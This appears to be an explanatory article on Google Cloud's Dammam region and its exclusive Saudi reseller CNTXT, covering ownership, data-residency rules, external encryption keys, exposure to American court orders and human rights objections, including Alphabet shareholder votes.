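# Google Cloud's Dammam region and Saudi Aramco's joint venture CNTXT

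## What Google and Aramco agreed, and who runs what

Google Cloud's Dammam region is a group of data centres in Dammam, a city in eastern Saudi Arabia, from which Google rents out computing power and storage. Google opened the region in November 2023 and runs it. Companies and public bodies in Saudi Arabia generally have to buy the service from CNTXT rather than from Google, and CNTXT also holds encryption keys for some of them. CNTXT is a joint venture between Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, which owns most of it, and Cognite, a Norwegian software firm. Much of the argument on both sides about the region concerns Aramco's majority stake in the company that sells Google's service to Saudi customers.

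SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud details plans for three new international cloud regions* (2020) describes a cloud region as a collection of zones, or data-centre modules, built close together. Each zone has its own power, so a customer that runs copies of a program in two zones should stay online when one fails. Customers choose the region in which a service runs, partly to reduce the delay for nearby users and partly because the choice determines the country where the data is stored. Google's technical name for the Dammam region is me-central2. When it opened, Google counted 39 regions and 118 zones worldwide.

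### From the 2018 memorandum to the 2023 opening

The first public reports described a more ambitious plan than a cloud region. In February 2018, Arab News' *Alphabet, Aramco in talks to build tech hub in Saudi Arabia* (2018) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that Google's parent company was discussing a jointly built technology hub with Aramco. It was unclear whose data the hub's data centres would hold or who would control them. According to Data Center Dynamics, the two sides originally considered a publicly listed joint venture with several data centres around the Kingdom.

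Google Cloud and Aramco's first agreement was only a memorandum of understanding. Aramco announced it at a forum of Saudi and American chief executives in New York, as one of a batch of arrangements with 14 American companies. Tahawul Tech's *Saudi Aramco joins with US tech giants in slew of deals* gives its purpose as to "jointly explore the potential establishment of cloud services". It committed neither company to build anything. The memorandum came before Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's tour of Silicon Valley (Bergen, 2020, *Google’s Aramco deal risks irking staff over oil, Saudi politics*). He met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on that tour in the first week of April 2018 (Morris, 2018, *Tim Cook and Sergey Brin Met With the Saudi Crown Prince*).

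More than two years later, on 21 December 2020, Aramco (2020) announced that its subsidiary Saudi Aramco Development Company had signed a "strategic alliance agreement" with Google Cloud that month. Google would "establish and operate" a new region in Saudi Arabia. A new company, still to be formed and subject to regulatory clearance, would sell the service, mainly to businesses in the Kingdom. Dave Stiver, a Google Cloud product manager quoted by TechRadar, likewise wrote that the seller would be a local reseller "sponsored by Aramco".

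Aramco estimated that the Saudi cloud market would be worth up to $10 billion by 2030. The same day, Bergen attributed a $30 billion estimate to Aramco, and no public source explains the difference. Some Google employees had already asked the company to avoid oil and gas work and authoritarian governments.

Google and Aramco both say they signed the agreement in December 2020. Google named Dammam as the site in 2021, as RCR Wireless' *Google Cloud expands global infrastructure* reported. The 2021 announcement added only the city, but it is probably why some accounts date the agreement to that year.

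Aramco and Cognite launched the reseller, CNTXT, on 19 June 2022, though they had expected it to be operating in 2021. It had its headquarters in Riyadh, with Abdullah Jarwan as chief executive.

Gupta (2023), a Google vice-president, wrote in *Expanding our infrastructure around the world* on 19 September 2023 that the Dammam region was "now open". Google held the official launch in Riyadh on 15 November 2023, and Google Cloud (2023) announced that Saudi customers could buy its services through CNTXT "starting today". Most likely, the data centres were running in September and Saudi sales began in November. Google marks the November date as the region's opening.

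### Who owns CNTXT

Several news reports in December 2020, including those by Data Center Dynamics and Sharma (*Aramco signs joint ventures with Google and Cognite to boost kingdom's digitalisation*), mistakenly called the Google deal a joint venture. The mistake is understandable because Google and Aramco had reportedly discussed a joint venture in 2018, and Aramco announced an actual joint venture on the same day as the Google alliance. The parties to that joint venture were Saudi Aramco Development Company and Cognite (Cognite, 2020).

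The merger filing also suggests that Google owns no part of CNTXT. Companies that form a large joint venture may have to notify the European Commission, even when the business will operate elsewhere. In the European Commission's *M.10182-SADC / COGNITE / JV* (2021), the notifying parties describe a Saudi company that would sell cloud products and related services under the joint control of Saudi Aramco Development Company and Cognite. Google is not a party. A notice of this kind identifies the shareholders that will control a venture, so it could leave out a small passive holding. But no public document shows Google holding shares in CNTXT, and Google called CNTXT a joint venture between Cognite and Aramco in its opening announcement.

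Aramco held 51% of CNTXT at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, which lists the company as Middle East Cloud and Digital Transformation Company Limited. The entry can be matched to CNTXT because the Saudi cloud regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, used both names together when it signed a training and development memorandum with the company (CST, 2023). The annual report does not name the holder of the other 49%, though Cognite is the only other owner that any of the parties has named.

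A 51% stake would normally make CNTXT an Aramco subsidiary, but Aramco classes it as a joint venture, saying that the shareholders' agreements do not give Aramco control. Jarwan's description of Aramco as "the majority owner of CNTXT", in a CNTXT release, is accurate about the shares but could wrongly suggest that Aramco controls the company. Under joint control, each parent can normally block major strategic decisions. The agreements are private, and it is not known which decisions need Cognite's consent.

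In February 2022 Aramco also bought 7.4% of its partner Cognite from the oil producer Aker BP, through a subsidiary called Aramco Overseas Company B.V. The price was about $113 million, according to Arab News' *Saudi Aramco buys 7.4 percent stake in Norwegian software firm Cognite* (2022). This is too small a holding to alter the balance of control at CNTXT, but if Cognite holds all of the remaining 49% of the venture, the stake gave Aramco an indirect interest of another 3.6 percentage points, for an economic share of nearly 55%.

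On 30 June 2026 the French industrial group Schneider Electric agreed to buy all of Cognite, Aramco's partner in CNTXT, for $3.1 billion in cash (Cognite, 2026). The sellers are Aker Capital and Cognite's minority shareholders, so any stake Aramco still has in Cognite would be sold too. Schneider Electric's *Simplified Notification of a Concentration* (2026), filed in Norway on 10 August, lists further merger filings in the United States and Austria and a review by the American committee that screens foreign investments. Neither company has announced that the sale is complete. Once it is, Schneider would take Cognite's place in CNTXT, unless the joint-venture agreement lets Aramco buy out a partner whose owner changes. Such clauses are common, but whether this agreement has one is not public.

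Aramco's side of the venture could also change. In October 2025 Aramco signed a non-binding plan to contribute AI assets to HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, though the announcement by PIF (2025), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, does not mention CNTXT. CNTXT's commercial relationship with Google seems intact, as Google Cloud listed it as a premier sponsor of its programme at LEAP, a technology fair in Riyadh, in August and September 2026.

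### Who does what

| Party | Part in the arrangement |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Establishes and operates the region; sells to customers with billing addresses outside Saudi Arabia |
| Saudi Aramco Development Company | Aramco subsidiary that signed the alliance with Google and the joint-venture agreement with Cognite |
| Cognite | Co-founder of CNTXT; makes Cognite Data Fusion, software that brings together data from industrial equipment |
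| CNTXT | Resells Google Cloud to Saudi-based customers and arranges their support; resells Cognite Data Fusion across the Middle East and North Africa |

CNTXT's exclusive position with Google became explicit only gradually. At the launch in June 2022, Cognite (2022) called CNTXT the "exclusive" reseller of Cognite Data Fusion but only the "reseller" of Google Cloud. By February 2023 the Saudi regulator was describing it as Google Cloud's exclusive partner, and Google set out the scope in November. Arab News' *CNTXT named Google Cloud Platform’s exclusive KSA reseller* (2023) reported that CNTXT would also support Google's other partners in the Kingdom, which install and manage cloud systems for clients, and help Saudi software firms sell through Google's online marketplace. The exclusivity therefore covers the resale of Google's platform, and other firms can still do the consulting around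 it.

Aramco, CNTXT's majority shareholder, is also a customer. It signed a master service agreement with CNTXT to extend its own use of Cognite Data Fusion.

### Who may buy, and from whom

According to Google Cloud's *Dammam region access*, customers with a Saudi billing address must buy Google Cloud services through CNTXT, whichever region they use. Customers who already had an account with Google must move their billing to CNTXT on a timetable Google sends them. They cannot buy technical support plans directly from Google and have to ask CNTXT what is available.

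Customers with a billing address elsewhere can still buy from Google or any authorised partner, but to use the Dammam region they need invoiced billing, in which Google sends a bill for past use instead of charging a credit card.

Four invented customers show how this works:

- A retailer in Jeddah has run its web shop from Google's Frankfurt region for years. It has no plans to use Dammam. It must still transfer its billing account to CNTXT, because its billing address is Saudi. The shop can stay in Frankfurt, but the retailer now has a different seller and a different place to go for support.
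- A German engineering group has a subsidiary in Riyadh. If the subsidiary buys Google Cloud for itself, it buys from CNTXT. If the head office in Munich buys, with a German billing address, it can deal with Google and still run the work in Dammam.
- A small Danish developer pays Google by credit card and wants a faster service for its Saudi users. It can stay with Google, but Dammam is closed to it until it has signed up for invoiced billing.
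- A Jordanian company sells payroll software that runs on Google Cloud, and a Saudi hospital wants it. The company can sell to the hospital directly. Google limits CNTXT's exclusivity to customers buying its platform "on a standalone basis", and lets firms sell their own products built on Google Cloud to Saudi users.

CNTXT is the seller to Saudi companies, even those whose data never enters Saudi Arabia, while a foreign company can keep data in Dammam without dealing with CNTXT.

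Google's press release for the launch included endorsements from three customers. Saudia, the national airline, said it was moving to a "cloud-only strategy" and running its SAP business-management software on Google Cloud. The technology chief of Qiddiya and Saudi Entertainment Ventures, which develop leisure projects, described using Google's data analysis tools to personalise visits. Wamid's chief executive spoke about privacy and regulation in financial services. None of the three customers specified what it had placed in Dammam. In 2020, when the region was still a plan, Google had also named Snap, the company behind Snapchat, and the online retailer Noon as early backers.

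### The terms that remain private

The companies have published how they divide the work but very little about the financial terms. Aramco's 2020 announcement contains no price, revenue-sharing formula or end date. Aramco's annual report lists CNTXT's line of business, its country and the 51% stake, but has dashes in the columns for financial assets, financial liabilities and interest income. The European filing covers the joint venture between Aramco and Cognite, not the contract with Google.

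It is also unclear who owns the land and the buildings. Google called the region a "significant investment" at the opening, and the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Al Swaha, spoke of "Google Cloud's investment", which suggests that Google paid for at least part of it. Neither gave an amount. Aramco's *CNTXT Cloud Solution* (2022) refers to the Kingdom's "first full-scale Google data center", which could describe a building Google owns or one it leases.

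The missing duration probably matters most to customers. Without it, a Saudi company cannot tell how long it will have to buy from CNTXT, or whether Google could appoint a second reseller if CNTXT's prices rose or its ownership changed.

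## The case for the region: Saudi data under Saudi control

Google, CNTXT and the Saudi regulators give broadly similar reasons for the region. Ministries, banks and large companies want the computing services that Google sells elsewhere, but Saudi law requires some of their data to stay in the Kingdom. Data centres in Dammam let them use these services without sending that data abroad. A remaining concern is that an American court could order Google, as an American company, to hand over a Saudi customer's files. CNTXT's answer is to hold the encryption keys outside Google's systems, so that it can refuse to unlock the data.

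In *Google Cloud expands services in Saudi Arabia* (2024), Google managers Ramamoorthy and Almadi wrote that this gives customers "the ability to deny access for any reason, including extraterritorial data requests". CNTXT's chief executive went further at the launch of the key service, promising "secure cloud migration for even the most sensitive workloads", according to MEA Tech Watch's *NTXT and Google Cloud Enhance Cybersecurity in Saudi Arabia with Sovereign Controls*. The regulator, CST, has more economic reasons. The aims of its *Cloud Computing Services Provisioning Regulations* (2023) include more investment in cloud computing and more competition among providers.

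### What has to stay in the country

The strictest rule bars registered cloud providers and their customers from moving Saudi government agencies' data out of the Kingdom in any form, unless another law or regulation specifically allows it (summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Cloud Computing Services Provisioning Regulations including data localisation requirements*). It is part of CST's current cloud regulations, which took effect on 10 October 2023 (CST, *Approval on the Update of the Cloud Computing Service Provisioning Regulations*, 2023), about five weeks before Google's official launch in Riyadh. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Saudi Arabia Cloud Compliance Part 1* (2026), the rule covers all government agency data, which would include a ministry's routine paperwork as well as its secrets.

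Private companies can hold government data too. Song and Yates explain in *Korean IT Expansion in Saudi Arabia* that files a company receives from a government agency keep their government classification. A builder that receives floor plans from a ministry therefore cannot treat them like its own business records.

The rules are slightly looser for banks and other financial institutions, which may host data abroad with the Saudi Central Bank's prior approval. But Morgan Lewis found that many cloud providers keep everything in the Kingdom to avoid the approval process.

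Personal data may also leave Saudi Arabia with safeguards. The Personal Data Protection Law took effect on 14 September 2023 and gave organisations a year to comply, according to DataGuidance. In August 2024, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), which oversees the law, issued rules setting out the safeguards required for transfers abroad, as King & Spalding's *International Personal Data Transfers Under Saudi Arabia’s Data Protection Law* explains. A common one is a set of standard clauses in the contract with the foreign recipient.

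No general residency rule appears to apply to a company's remaining data, such as product designs or stock records. Some industries, including communications, have their own rules.

The National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) also used to have residency rules, which older guides still cite. Its *Essential Cybersecurity Controls* apply to government bodies and to private operators of critical national infrastructure. The 2024 version dropped the requirement to host data in the Kingdom, as Bird & Bird's *KSA* points out. The *Cloud Cybersecurity Controls* (2024), an additional set for cloud providers and their customers, dropped two similar requirements, one covering storage, processing and disaster recovery and the other covering monitoring and support.

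Government data still could not leave Saudi Arabia freely after these deletions. NCA handed the subject to the National Data Management Office, part of SDAIA, and told organisations to consult that office before acting. CST's ban also stayed in force. The change could matter more for monitoring and support, because a foreign engineer may be able to do the same work as a Saudi one on data that never leaves Dammam.

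### Changes still in draft

In April 2025, SDAIA proposed amendments to the data protection rules that would require organisations sending personal data abroad to join a national register (Digital Policy Alert, *Saudi Data and AI Authority opened consultation on proposed amendments*). By July 2026 it had published three more drafts connected with the law (DGA Group, *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy*, 2026), and it opened a further consultation on 6 October (Digital Policy Alert, *Saudi Data and AI Authority closes consultation on proposed amendments*). A company planning to keep customer records abroad can expect at least some of its paperwork to change.

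CST put a more unusual proposal, the draft Global AI Hub Law, out for consultation on 14 April 2025. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), it would create three types of hub and allow "data embassies", private data centres in Saudi Arabia that hold a foreign entity's data under foreign law. Estonia and Luxembourg set the precedent in 2017 (Reed Smith, *A new framework for data embassies*).

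The draft law would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette. In *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, from late 2025, Introl expected a final text in early 2026. But the law was still under review in June, according to *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), a blog post from Across Africa News that is the most recent public account of its status. The proposal is mainly for foreign customers, so it offers little to a Saudi ministry. Still, it shows that the Saudi authorities accept that data can sit in one country and be governed by the law of another, which complicates the case for Dammam.

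### What Class C permits

CST sorts cloud providers into four registration classes, according to the customers and data they may handle. The permissions in the table come from CST's *Registered Cloud Computing Services Providers*, and the certificates come from its *Cloud Computing Registration*. The tiers in the last column grade how well a data centre keeps running when equipment fails.

| Class | Customers | Government data | Data-centre certificate |
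|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying | Individuals and private companies, except financial ones | None | None yet |
| A | Individuals, companies, non-profits and government | Public | Tier 2 or above, or the ISO/IEC 27001 security standard |
| B | As for Class A | Public and confidential | Tier 3 or above |
| C | As for Class A | Public, confidential, secret and top secret | Tier 3 or above |

CST's *Registration Guide in the Qualifying Category for Provision of Cloud Computing Services* (2023) describes the Qualifying class as a one-year registration for providers still working towards one of the other classes. Registration in the main classes lasts three years and is free.

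The Dammam region has a Class C registration. Google Cloud says it qualified after the National Cybersecurity Authority assessed it against both the Essential Cybersecurity Controls and the Cloud Cybersecurity Controls. This is good evidence for the region, since it means the Saudi authorities have accepted Google's data centres for the state's most sensitive files. It doesn't show that Google is the only suitable host, because any provider with the same registration could hold those files, and the registration doesn't protect them from foreign court orders.

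### A ministry, a retailer and a software firm

A ministry that wants to put secret files in the cloud needs a Class C provider and has to keep the files in the Kingdom, so Dammam is the only Google region that qualifies. NCA's cloud controls apply to the ministry as well as to Google. They require Google to get the ministry's approval before Google staff or contractors access any of the ministry's systems, and to fill cybersecurity posts in its Saudi data centres with Saudi nationals. The ministry would have to buy through CNTXT, and would probably want CNTXT's external encryption keys.

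The Jeddah retailer with a web shop in Frankfurt has much more freedom. Its customers' names and addresses are personal data, but it can keep them in Germany if it satisfies the transfer rules. NCA has separate controls for private companies. A retailer with more than 250 full-time employees, or annual revenue above 200 million riyals, would have to implement 65 of them, according to CMS's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia issues new Cybersecurity Controls for the Private Sector*.

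The retailer's position could change if it won a contract to supply a ministry and received government files, which would have to stay in the Kingdom. It might also face the stricter government controls if the state owned part of it. Bird & Bird complain that the essential controls cover the government's "companies and entities" without distinguishing full ownership from a small stake. The distinction matters because the Saudi state invests so widely.

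If the Jordanian payroll firm's client is a public Saudi hospital, the hospital's staff records are likely to count as government data, and the firm would need to run its software in Dammam or in another registered data centre in the Kingdom. If the hospital is private, the firm could run the software from abroad under the personal data rules.

The firm itself probably doesn't have to register with CST. Whoever has "direct or effective control" of the data centre or its critical infrastructure must register, and in Dammam that is Google. But Song and Yates warn that the cloud regulations' general duties, on matters such as contract terms and liability for illegal content, also apply to software firms. The hospital may also use its contract to pass its own cybersecurity obligations on to the firm. Morgan Lewis adds that Saudi clients usually expect an Arabic or bilingual contract, prices in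 riyals and support staff in the country.

So the ministry and the public hospital have a strong legal reason to use the Dammam region, and a bank that wants to avoid an approval process has a fairly strong one. For the retailer, the region is mostly a convenience.

### How the external keys work

Cloud providers normally encrypt stored data and keep the keys themselves, which means they can also decrypt it. External key management takes one of the necessary keys away from the provider. In outline, it works like this:

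1. The ministry saves a file in Dammam. Google encrypts the file with a data key, and the external key manager locks that data key with a second key. Google stores the encrypted file and the locked data key.
2. When someone needs the file, Google sends the locked data key to the external manager and states a reason for the request. This is the feature Google calls Key Access Justifications. The reason might be that the ministry's own software is opening the file, that the ministry has asked for technical support, or that Google has received a legal demand.
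3. The external manager compares the reason with the ministry's policy, then approves or refuses. The check is almost certainly automatic in most cases, since a busy database may need keys many times a day.
4. If the manager approves, it unlocks the data key and Google's servers decrypt the file. If it refuses, Google has a file it can't read.

The second key never leaves the external manager. But once the manager approves a request, the file is readable on Google's servers while the software is working on it. If the manager refuses later requests, that may not stop a program that already has the file's data key in memory.

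CNTXT operates the key manager and, in the words of Ramamoorthy and Almadi, "configures and enforces key access policies on behalf of customers". Customers therefore depend on CNTXT to carry out their wishes. CNTXT runs the service with the Saudi Information Technology Company (SITE), which belongs to the sovereign wealth fund PIF, and Fortanix, a security company based in California. SITE provides Data Shield, a product that runs on Fortanix's key-management software.

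The design fits NCA's controls, which suggest keeping backup keys in trusted storage "strictly external to cloud". But with this design, the customer can lose access to its own data if the key manager fails or someone loses a key, so NCA requires providers and customers to have a way to recover from such a loss.

### CNTXT's packages and Google's own

CNTXT sells two packages of controls, Foundation and Advanced. Google Cloud describes both as external encryption keys with stated reasons for access, plus local support, and doesn't explain how they differ. Google also sells its own package, mainly for organisations based outside Saudi Arabia that don't want a local partner. The comparison below draws on Google Cloud's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia Data Boundary Advanced by CNTXT* and *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia (KSA) Data Boundary with Access Justifications*.

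| | CNTXT's Advanced package | Google's KSA Data Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Where customers can create new resources | Dammam only | Dammam only |
| Keys | New keys must be external; at least 22 services must use customer-managed keys | One named service must use customer-managed keys; no external key manager among the supported products |
| Support staff | In Saudi Arabia | Anywhere in the world |
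| Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications | Not supported | Not supported |

Google's own package costs nothing extra and gives customers data residency, a record of Google's administrative access, and a chance to approve that access. It doesn't keep encryption keys from Google, so the argument about refusing foreign demands applies only to CNTXT's packages. Customers who want that protection agree to two sets of terms. Google Cloud's *Scope of Data Boundary by Partners Solutions* covers the software that connects Google to an external key manager and reports the reasons for access, while CNTXT provides its services under a separate agreement.

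Customers of the Advanced package give up some features for the extra control. They can't suspend a virtual machine or use the fast disks attached directly to a server, because Google can't encrypt either with customer-managed keys. Several monitoring tools are also turned off.

The lack of Google's AI platform, Vertex AI, is probably the larger sacrifice. Google launched the main Vertex AI services in Dammam in May 2024 and advertised them in the same announcement as CNTXT's key service. But Vertex AI isn't on the list of supported products for either package, and Google advises against using unlisted products without careful checks. A ministry with secret files can use Google's databases and storage under the tightest controls, but it would have to use Vertex AI outside those controls.

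### An American order for data in Dammam

Of all foreign demands for data, Saudi customers most often worry about those made under the CLOUD Act, an American law passed in March 2018. The Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if they store it abroad. Prosecutors still need a warrant or another suitable order. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails it kept in Ireland, and the law settled the matter in the prosecutors' favour.

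Some cloud vendors use the US government's power to demand data as a selling point against American companies. MomentumX argues that a provider's home government can demand data wherever it is stored, so an Amazon region in Riyadh would make no difference. MomentumX stands to gain from this argument, but it is right about the location of the data. Google runs the Dammam region, so a US court would probably find that Google controls what is stored there.

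The Act lets a provider such as Google ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has a data-access agreement with the United States. Saudi Arabia has not signed one, though Britain and Australia have. Google could still ask the judge to weigh the conflict with Saudi law under older legal principles. CST's ban on exporting government data would give it a serious argument, though it might lose anyway.

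Suppose an American court orders Google to produce the ministry's files, and the ministry uses CNTXT's Advanced package. Google can copy the encrypted files, but to read them it has to send a request to CNTXT's external key manager, giving a legal demand as the reason. CNTXT can refuse the request. The CLOUD Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt everything they store, so Google could hand over the unreadable files and explain that it doesn't have the key. Google and CNTXT's claim is therefore sound for stored data in supported products.

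It depends on Google giving the true reason. American courts can forbid a provider from telling a customer about an order, and the customer cannot independently check the real reason for a request that looks routine.

The keys also don't cover everything Google could produce. Google needs some information about its customers to run the service, such as account details, database names and records of who logged in. The Advanced package also has a gap in two of Google's databases, Bigtable and Spanner. Google uses a small sample of the labels that identify individual rows to divide large tables among its machines. The sampled labels can contain customer data, and Google Cloud says its staff can read them for support and debugging, outside the package's access controls. If a ministry used national identity numbers as row labels, Google staff could read some of those numbers.

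Another problem is that a global web address doesn't by itself guarantee that a request stays in the Kingdom on its way to Dammam. Google says that services whose requests carry customer data have a regional address, which customers of the package must use. But the supported list gives only a global address for some services, including Secure Source Manager, which stores program code, and Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs. By Google's rule, requests to those addresses shouldn't carry customer data, though a customer might well regard its code or settings as sensitive.

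Customers can create gaps in the protection themselves. An administrator with enough authority can turn on an unsupported part of BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, and Google will send a warning but won't prevent it. Staff can also query protected BigQuery data from a project outside the package, and Google leaves it to the customer to stop them.

Data is hardest to protect while it is in use. When the ministry's software is working on a file, the file is readable in the memory of a Google machine, and the key manager has already approved access. Google also installs helper programs that can read such data on virtual machines, and it may update them by default. The Advanced package turns off some diagnostic tools that could expose memory, and customers can replace the helper programs with their own. Customers can also choose machines that encrypt their memory, but the package doesn't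 require it. An American court's power to make Google capture data while it is in use is less certain than its power to demand stored files. If a court could do so, CNTXT could not protect data already readable in memory by refusing a key.

American authorities could also approach Fortanix, which is within reach of US courts and whose software runs the key manager. If Fortanix only supplies the software, it has no keys to surrender. The public descriptions suggest this, since they name CNTXT as the operator, but they don't rule out Fortanix staff having some access for maintenance. A ministry that plans to rely on the keys would want its contract with CNTXT to state what access, if any, Fortanix has.

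## The case against the region: access by the Saudi state

Critics of the Dammam region worry more about the Saudi government than about American courts. The government has jailed people for what they wrote anonymously online, and human rights groups fear it could use data in Dammam to identify more anonymous writers. CNTXT's external encryption keys do little to address this fear, because CNTXT and SITE, which run the key service, are both Saudi companies with state owners.

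### The joint statement of May 2021

In May 2021, 32 organisations and seven individuals urged Google to halt its plans until it could show publicly how it would limit the harm to human rights. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* gives the full text of their appeal and lists the signatories. Some reports, including one by Data Center Dynamics, described the signatories as 39 human rights groups. The mistake probably comes from Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia*, a press release in which Amnesty said it was joining "38 other human rights groups and individuals".

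The signatories' case rests mostly on the Saudi state's record. Since 2017 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has overseen mass arrests of clerics, academics and women's rights activists. In 2017 the royal court also took direct oversight of the prosecution service and the security agencies. A prosecutor who asked Google for a customer's files would therefore answer to the king and the crown prince, the people a dissident is most likely to have criticised. The authorities have also acted without any legal process, as in 2017, when they detained prominent businessmen and officials and pressed them to sign over assets in return for release.

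Some of the evidence concerns spying. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research centre, concluded with "high confidence" that in 2018 spyware infected the phone of a Saudi activist living in Canada. That year an Amnesty employee received a Saudi-related message with links that would have installed Pegasus, a surveillance tool from the Israeli company NSO Group.

The Twitter case is the closest precedent for critics' fears about Google. In 2019 the US Justice Department charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said the two men had looked up private information about the kingdom's critics. Alzabarah had already fled the United States. A court convicted Abouammo in 2022 and sentenced him that December to more than three years in prison. SumOfUs (2023), a campaign group since renamed Ekō, cited this outcome to shareholders of Google's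 parent company, Alphabet.

The harm to people is harder to establish. Ali al-Ahmed, a Saudi dissident who sued Twitter, blames the spying for the death, torture or disappearance of some of his contacts. The joint statement also describes the case of Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, who received a 20-year sentence in April 2021 for anonymous tweets, but the signatories don't say that the two employees exposed him.

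The case is strong evidence that the Saudi state will recruit insiders at an American company to get data it can't obtain by asking. It is weaker evidence that the location of data centres matters, since the two men worked for Twitter in the United States.

The signatories made four requests of Google:

- Carry out thorough human rights due diligence, consult the people at risk, and publish a summary of the findings and remedies.
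- Say which government requests it will refuse because they conflict with human rights norms.
- Explain how it will reduce the risks before it builds regions in other countries with similar problems.
- Adopt minimum standards for choosing where to host cloud services.

The digital rights group Access Now, one of the signatories, also used its own release, *Saudi's human rights track record says it all*, to ask Google to shield staff from pressure to exceed their authorised access.

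### Google's unpublished assessment

Access Now and CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, wrote to Google in January 2021, and Human Rights Watch followed in February. They asked what access the Saudi government would have to data stored in the cloud region, how Google would vet employees, and what it would do about demands that were legal in Saudi Arabia but contrary to international human rights standards. Google answered some of these critics.

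Google replied that it had an independent human rights assessment of the region and had taken steps to address the matters the assessment identified (Access Now, 2021). It didn't publish the findings, name the assessor or list the steps. According to SumOfUs, Google confirmed in December 2021 that the assessment would stay private. Google doesn't appear to have published the findings or the steps since.

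Access Now also wrote to Snap, which Google had named as an early backer of the region. Snap answered that only cached "public content" passed through Google Cloud, and Google removed Snap's name from its blog post.

Alphabet defended its position in its *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022), telling shareholders that it considers human rights when choosing sites and already publishes enough for investors to judge its approach. It pointed to its human rights website, its reports on government requests, and a December 2021 blog post about its new regions. In its *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023), it added that the Global Network Initiative, a body it co-founded to protect free expression and privacy, had found the company was making good-faith efforts to follow the group's principles.

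These disclosures cover Google's general procedures, but the critics want to know what the assessor found in one country. Access Now's *Letter to Alphabet Shareholders* (2022), which 20 organisations signed, makes this objection. The United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, which Alphabet says it upholds, call for formal reporting where there is a risk of severe harm. Google has published a summary of an outside human rights assessment before, for a tool that recognises celebrities' faces. There may be good reasons to keep some safeguards in Dammam secret, but they wouldn't justify withholding a summary.

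A better argument for Google is that the region is for businesses. Nothing in the public terms would move a dissident's Gmail account to Dammam, so Marwa Fatafta of Access Now went too far when she said Google was "handing over personal data directly into the palms of a brutal regime". But businesses hold personal data too. An airline has records of who flew where, a hospital has records of who was ill, and the operator of a discussion app may be able to identify who wrote an anonymous post.

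### What shareholders voted for

SumOfUs took the dispute to Alphabet's annual meetings in 2022 and 2023. It proposed that the board publish a report on placing data centres in "countries of significant human rights concern". Saudi Arabia was the main example, but the proposal also covered Indonesia, Qatar and India. Alphabet could have left confidential information out of the report.

The proposal failed both times. The counts below come from Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2022) and Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023). The last two rows combine these counts with the ownership tables in the proxy statements and assume that every insider voted against it. The totals are much larger in 2023 because Alphabet had split each share into 20.

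| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for | 102,603,593 | 1,670,256,263 |
| Votes against | 498,995,355 | 11,071,345,807 |
| Share in favour | 17.1% | 13.1% |
| Share in favour without directors and officers | 49.0% | 33.8% |
| Share in favour without directors, officers and Eric Schmidt | 57.6% | 38.7% |

PRI's *Human Rights Assessment of Data Center Siting at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in the investor network's database, puts shareholder support in 2022 at 17.31%, which doesn't match the official count. Access Now's *Google’s plans in Saudi Arabia* (2022) reported that 57.6% of independent shareholders voted in favour.

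Access Now's figure fits the official count only if insiders cast about 70% of the votes, all against. This is plausible at Alphabet, where Class B shares carry ten votes each and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of them. In April 2022 directors and officers controlled 392.1 million votes. Schmidt, a former chief executive no longer on the board, controlled another 31.4 million. Together these equal 70.4% of the votes cast for or against.

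The 57.6% figure is therefore right only if Schmidt counts as an insider; otherwise, support falls just short of half. Christina O'Connell, who handled the proposal for SumOfUs, used both figures in 2023. The group's letter to shareholders gave 57.60%, but she gave 48.97% in a statement to Access Now (2023).

The lower figure is more useful for comparison. As You Sow's *Alphabet Inc* (2021) reports 64.9% independent support for a water-risk proposal at the same 2022 meeting, and that percentage appears to exclude only directors and officers. By the same measure, the data-centre proposal received less support from independent investors, though about half of their votes is still a lot for a proposal that management opposed.

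Support for the data-centre proposal fell in 2023, but this may have had little to do with Saudi Arabia. Support for a proposal at Alphabet for a report on climate lobbying also fell, from 19.0% to 14.2%. O'Connell said Alphabet had refused "any and all engagement" with the shareholders behind the data-centre proposal. Alphabet wrote that it had shared its existing disclosures with them, so there was at least some contact.

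Later proposals were broader and won less support. One on human rights due diligence in conflict-affected and high-risk areas won about 4.5% of the vote in 2025, according to Equibles. In June 2026, investors asked for a report on how gaps in Google's oversight could help governments misuse its cloud, with an Israeli government contract as their main example. Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported the proposal (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). Alphabet again said its existing disclosures were enough, and the proposal won 6.03%, according to PRI.

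### A demand to Google

The votes showed how concerned investors were, but not whether the Saudi state can access the data. Suppose a company in Riyadh hosts a discussion app in the Dammam region, and the police want to know who owns an anonymous account.

The Saudi authorities could ask Google for data. Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law would probably not prevent this, because it lets organisations disclose personal data to public bodies for security purposes. Google might also comply to protect its business in the Kingdom, and the authorities could threaten its local staff.

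American law gives Google a reason to refuse Saudi government requests for customers' data. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids American providers to give the contents of customers' communications to a foreign government that has no data-access agreement with the United States, and Saudi Arabia has none. The ban doesn't cover basic records about Google's own customer, and its protection of a company's database in a foreign data centre is less certain.

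If Google chose to comply, it could read the app company's database unless the company used CNTXT's keys.

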